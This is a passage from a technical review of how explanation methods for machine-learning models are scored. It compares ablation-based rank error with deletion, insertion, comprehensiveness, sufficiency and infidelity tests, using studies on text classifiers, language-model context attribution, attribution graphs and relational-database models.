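Tau was about 0.375 higher when the explained model was a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, rather than a recurrent network. This is probably because a recurrent network's internal state at one word also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight on "film" may reflect the "dreadful" before it. Noise in the ablation effects can't fully explain the low figures, because those effects agreed with gradients better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

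In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) intervened on the attention weights in trained text classifiers without changing the input words. Ranking the weights by a gradient-based score often predicted the effects of these interventions better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title, *Attention is not Explanation*.

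Results for more recent language models are mixed. *ICE* (2026) reports win rates for attention, with 50 to 55% counting as near random. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the rate for Llama-3.2 was 86.4% when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it replaced them with retrieved text. For Qwen, the rate was about 77% either way. Whether attention scored higher for Llama or for Qwen therefore depended on the removal rule.

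### Passages in a prompt

People who use a language model to answer questions about documents often want to know which passages the answer came from. Research on this question, known as context attribution, commonly defines a passage's importance as its ablation effect, under the name leave-one-out. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{effect}_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C_{\setminus i}, X)$$

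where $Y$ is the model's response, $X$ the question, $C$ the set of passages and $C_{\setminus i}$ the set without passage $i$. The effect covers the whole response, so a long answer gets a single ranking of passages even if different sentences came from different places.

The paper then uses the effects to distinguish what the model took from its prompt and what it already knew. It sets negative effects to zero and converts the rest to shares of the total. With k passages, a share of at least 1/k counts as support from the prompt, and anything smaller counts as prior knowledge. This rule can fail when two passages state the same fact, because both can have an effect of zero and the fact is then wrongly attributed to prior knowledge.

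Many methods in this field therefore aim to reproduce the same ablation ranking they are tested against. Liaw and colleagues describe earlier methods that estimate leave-one-out effects by reusing stored computations, testing groups of passages before single ones, or running a smaller model instead of the original. A low rank error for such a method would mean that the shortcut is accurate, much as it would for CXPlain.

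Comparing integrated gradients with ablation is more informative, because the method was not designed to estimate the effects of removing features. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) made this comparison for two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten randomly chosen responses per model, the correlation was lower when all tokens were included. The suggested reason is that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise has more influence.

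Rank measures are especially prone to this problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can explain closed ones, found that scores near zero made Spearman's rho less stable than Pearson's correlation. But rho was the higher of the two when the paper pooled its data to compare the magnitude of perturbations with unsigned scores. Rho was 0.489, while the squared Pearson correlation was 0.108, which implies a correlation of about 0.33. A relationship that rises steadily but not in a straight line can produce such a gap.

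### Attribution graphs inside a model

Some explanations score the connections between internal features instead of the parts of an input. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs of these connections for FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. They trained a second set of networks to rewrite parts of the model's computation as learned features, then calculated how strongly each feature should influence the others.

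Mazur and colleagues tested each graph by ablating its 30 most influential features one at a time in the original generator, subtracting each feature's contribution at one position. They then measured how much the input to each of the other 29 features changed, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. At most half of these pairs can show an effect, because a feature can influence only later layers within one pass. They discarded pairs that had neither a predicted nor a measured effect.

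| Feature the graph explains | Graphs | Mean Spearman (range) | Mean Pearson (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 51 | 0.68 (0.35 to 0.90) | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.91) |
| Text feature | 35 | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.73) | 0.74 (0.37 to 0.93) |

These correlations are well above the 0.26 to 0.28 that Xie and Al-Moubayed found for SHAP on GPT-2's internal features, but they were testing whether scores for one network carried over to another. Mazur and colleagues cite a mean of 0.72 from a related 2025 test on a language model.

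Pearson's correlation is higher because a few strong connections dominate it, and the graphs predict those well. Among the weaker connections, pairs with similar predictions had measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. So the graphs are better at finding the main connections than at ordering the weaker ones, and mistakes in that ordering would increase rank error.

The figures may be somewhat generous, because the graphs came from the paper's own case studies and the 30 features were those the graph rated highest, so the test can't detect an important feature that the graph missed. They may also be somewhat harsh, because each receiving feature has its own scale and pooling all the pairs mixes effects in different units. Ranking the sources separately for each receiving feature would avoid this and would also be closer to rank error.

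Which method scores best can depend on whether the test compares ranks or sizes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared three ways of extracting features from conversations with a language model. On 300 conversations, it correlated the 40 strongest connections in each graph with the effects of intervening on them. Features computed for each token had the highest Spearman correlation, while a nested set of features had the highest Pearson correlation. The signs matched almost 100% of the time for all three methods, so sign agreement didn't distinguish them.

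### Columns of a relational database

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using rank error. The models it explains use several linked tables to predict, for example, whether a Formula 1 driver will fail to finish a race in the next month. The study covers eight prediction tasks on four databases with between 21 and 140 columns.

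The researchers ablated one column at a time, replacing numbers and text with the mean, dates with the median and categories with the most frequent value. A column's importance was the average absolute change in the prediction over all test cases, so each ranking describes a whole dataset. They compared these rankings with those from two estimates of Shapley values and from mask learning, which searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

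To compare two rankings, they treated scores within 1% of the full range as tied and gave every column outside the top k the average of the remaining ranks. With N columns, and with $\sigma_1(i)$ and $\sigma_2(i)$ as column i's ranks in the two lists, their measure simplifies to

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |\sigma_1(i) - \sigma_2(i)|}{kN}$$

On tasks that predict a number, ablation and the two Shapley estimates ranked the columns very similarly. They agreed less on classification tasks, and mask learning often differed from the other three. Kernel SHAP, the faster Shapley estimate, took a median of 9.3 times as long as ablation. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest that ablation can often replace Shapley values, which is encouraging given the earlier concern about "or" models. But ablation and both Shapley estimates used the same replacement values, and averaging over a dataset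 can hide disagreements about individual predictions.

They also report that agreement on these numerical tasks grew with k, and some of that growth is arithmetic. If there are no ties, two random orders have an average similarity of

$$\frac{k}{N} - \frac{k^2-1}{3N^2}$$

That is about 0.05 when k is 5% of the columns, 0.19 at 20% and 0.67 at 100%. At 100%, even a completely reversed ranking scores 0.5.

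### What the rival tests measure

Most papers evaluate explanations with other tests. Shanklin and colleagues restate eight of these tests in a common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class, $x_{\setminus S}$ the input with the features in $S$ removed, $x_S$ the input with only those features kept, and $S_k$ the explanation's top $k$ features.

These symbols give formulas for the deletion and insertion tests from the previous section. This version of deletion averages the fall in the score over up to L removals (the area over the deletion curve) instead of the score itself, so higher is better in both tests:

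$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})\right] \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x_{S_k})$$

Both tests remove features together, so they can detect duplicates that hide each other's effects. They also give more weight to mistakes that change the score a lot. But they don't show which feature is ranked wrongly, and features near the bottom of the ranking hardly affect the result.

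Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a selected set of features R, such as the words a method highlights:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness means the model relied on something in the set. Low sufficiency means the set alone maintains the score. Rank error can't test this because it never removes more than one feature at a time. Neither measure depends on the order within R.

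Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores. If $I$ is a random alteration of the input and $\phi$ the list of importance scores, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

When each alteration switches off one feature, infidelity is the mean squared gap between scores and ablation effects, so an infidelity of zero guarantees a rank error of zero. An infidelity close to zero doesn't, because scores can put dozens of tiny effects in the wrong order while adding almost nothing to infidelity. Scores in perfect order but on the wrong scale have no rank error but a large infidelity.

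Faithfulness correlation removes random subsets S of a fixed size and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of the subset's importance scores:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \text{corr}_S\left(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\right)$$

The test uses Pearson's correlation, so it ignores the scale of the scores but not their relative size. It removes features together, in sets that don't depend on the explanation. When each set has one feature, it compares the same quantities as rank error, but without converting them to ranks. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a version with Spearman's rho, called the linear datamodeling score, for passages in a prompt. Some methods come close to training on this test. ContextCite, as *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, removes random sets of sentences, fits the weights that best predict the response's probability,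 and uses those weights as its scores.

### When rank error and deletion disagree

Suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions from five features, with A adding 10, B 1.0, C 0.9, D 0.8 and E 0.7. The features don't interact, so ablating one lowers the output by the amount it adds. One explanation ranks A first but reverses the order of the others. Another swaps A and B but ranks the rest correctly.

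| Order in the explanation | Rank errors of A, B, C, D, E | Mean rank error | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A E D C B | 0, 3, 1, 1, 3 | 1.6 | 9.67 |
| B A C D E | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 8.33 |

The swap does much better on rank error, since the reversal's 1.6 is exactly the chance level for five features. The reversal does better on deletion, scoring almost as well as the perfect order (9.83), because removing A first immediately lowers the output by 10. Most users would probably agree with the deletion result, since the last four features barely differ. Someone who reads only the first two reasons and needs both to be right would not, because the reversal leaves B out of those two.

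Interactions between features can produce a more extreme conflict. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table identifies three explanations by their top two features and adds mean rank error to the three tests in the original example.

| Top two features | Mean rank error | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
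|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The explanation in the first row gives every ablation effect exactly, yet it scores worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The last row's explanation has the worst possible rank error for four features but scores best on comprehensiveness. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone has little effect, but with both removed, features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1. The first row does better than the last on the full deletion curve (13.2 against 12.2), as it does on rank error, so even two tests that remove the top features first can disagree.

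### How often do the tests agree in practice?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that classified 86% of test images correctly, and explained its predictions with four methods plus an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the explanations with deletion curves and the one-pixel version of faithfulness correlation, estimated from 100 randomly chosen pixels. They replaced pixels with either the mean or random colors.

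To see whether a test ranks the methods consistently, they treated each image as a judge and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. They also correlated the scores that different tests gave to the same explanations.

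They concluded that the tests could be unreliable for individual images, that details such as the replacement color had a significant effect, and that the tests weren't measuring the same notion of faithfulness. The disagreement between tests matters most for rank error, since one of them uses the same one-at-a-time effects. A low alpha is harder to interpret, because one method may really explain frogs better than ships while another does the opposite, and a perfect test would then rank the methods differently from image to image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts the same reliability checks and notes that a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

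Results on tabular data show a similar split. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and ablation to three types of model on 32 datasets. They grouped the results by model accuracy and by whether all the models were right or all wrong. On a test that compares importance scores with the effects of altering features, ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across the groups, Kernel SHAP between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50.

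Pereira and colleagues attribute ablation's high scores to the logic it shares with the test. On a deletion test, the three methods' average scores differed by at most about 0.04 within any group. They consider deletion the fairer comparison, but it hardly distinguishes LIME from ablation, so it may be insensitive. A random ranking would have helped to settle this, because if it had scored about the same as the three methods, the deletion test would have been uninformative.

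Two explanations can also score about the same on a test while selecting different features. In one of Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' tasks, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of 0.68 over the top 20% of columns, but removing or keeping either method's top columns changed the predictions by almost the same amount. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods with the same amount of the input kept. Its versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness still favor different explanations, since some explanations pick out a compact set of words that is enough for the output and others cover the evidence more broadly.

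*ICE* found almost no correlation between faithfulness and the overlap of highlighted words with human annotations. It tested two explanation methods on three language models. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04, and none was significant.

### Models with known importances

One way to find out which test is wrong is to build a model whose workings are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each shows one kind of behavior. One network computes a weighted sum, another lets one feature cancel a second, and others compute "and" and "or". They chose this over training because a trained network may not follow the pattern in its training data, and a correct explanation of it would then look wrong. Where the correct scores are known, the benchmark usually measures an explanation's mean squared error against them.

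Such models can also test the ablation ranking. One of the networks depends on a feature exactly when its value is zero, as a heart monitor should when the heart rate is 0. Replacing that value with zero changes nothing, so ablation with zeros would rank the feature last or tied for last. An explanation that correctly ranked it first would then have a large rank error.

However, building the model yourself doesn't always settle which importance scores are correct. For "or", the ablation effects and the Shapley values differ, so a designer who knows every weight in the network still has to choose which to treat as correct.

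It's also uncertain how far the results carry over to larger models. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to generate images with known correct explanations. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results from those models didn't predict what they later found with more complex ones.

### Different questions or unreliable tests?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicting tests can each be legitimate, because faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of scores can be read in several ways, each of which needs a different test. It could mean that the output will fall by these amounts if the features change, that the features matter in this order, or that the top few are enough to produce the output.

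They support this by writing all eight tests in one form. Each test specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Rank error isn't among the eight, but it fits the same form. It removes one feature at a time, pairs each change in output with the feature's score, and combines the pairs by averaging the differences in rank.

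The purpose of an explanation can then narrow the choice. Their example is the notice that a US lender sends to a rejected applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if it was wrong.

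The ablation ranking puts those two factors first, and the Shapley order has the worst possible mean rank error against it. That is a fair criticism of the Shapley order for an applicant looking for something to correct. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should always use single removals, because removing one factor at a time would miss a penalty that either factor alone could trigger.

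Others draw a harsher conclusion from the same conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study of such tests, in which Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite researchers working on graph neural networks who question whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal.

The two views are compatible, since a test can be designed to measure something useful and still measure it badly. Shanklin and colleagues prove that exact, error-free versions of three tests can conflict, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is unreliable. Their proof uses a model built for the purpose, so it doesn't establish how many conflicts in published studies arise this way. In Nieradzik and colleagues' experiments, deletion with black pixels ranked a random map above GradCAM on average.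 A difference in purpose can't plausibly explain that result, because a random map contains no accurate information about the model under any interpretation. Controls like this can expose a bad test without an agreed definition of faithfulness. When tests pass these controls and still disagree, the choice between them has to depend on what the user needs to know.
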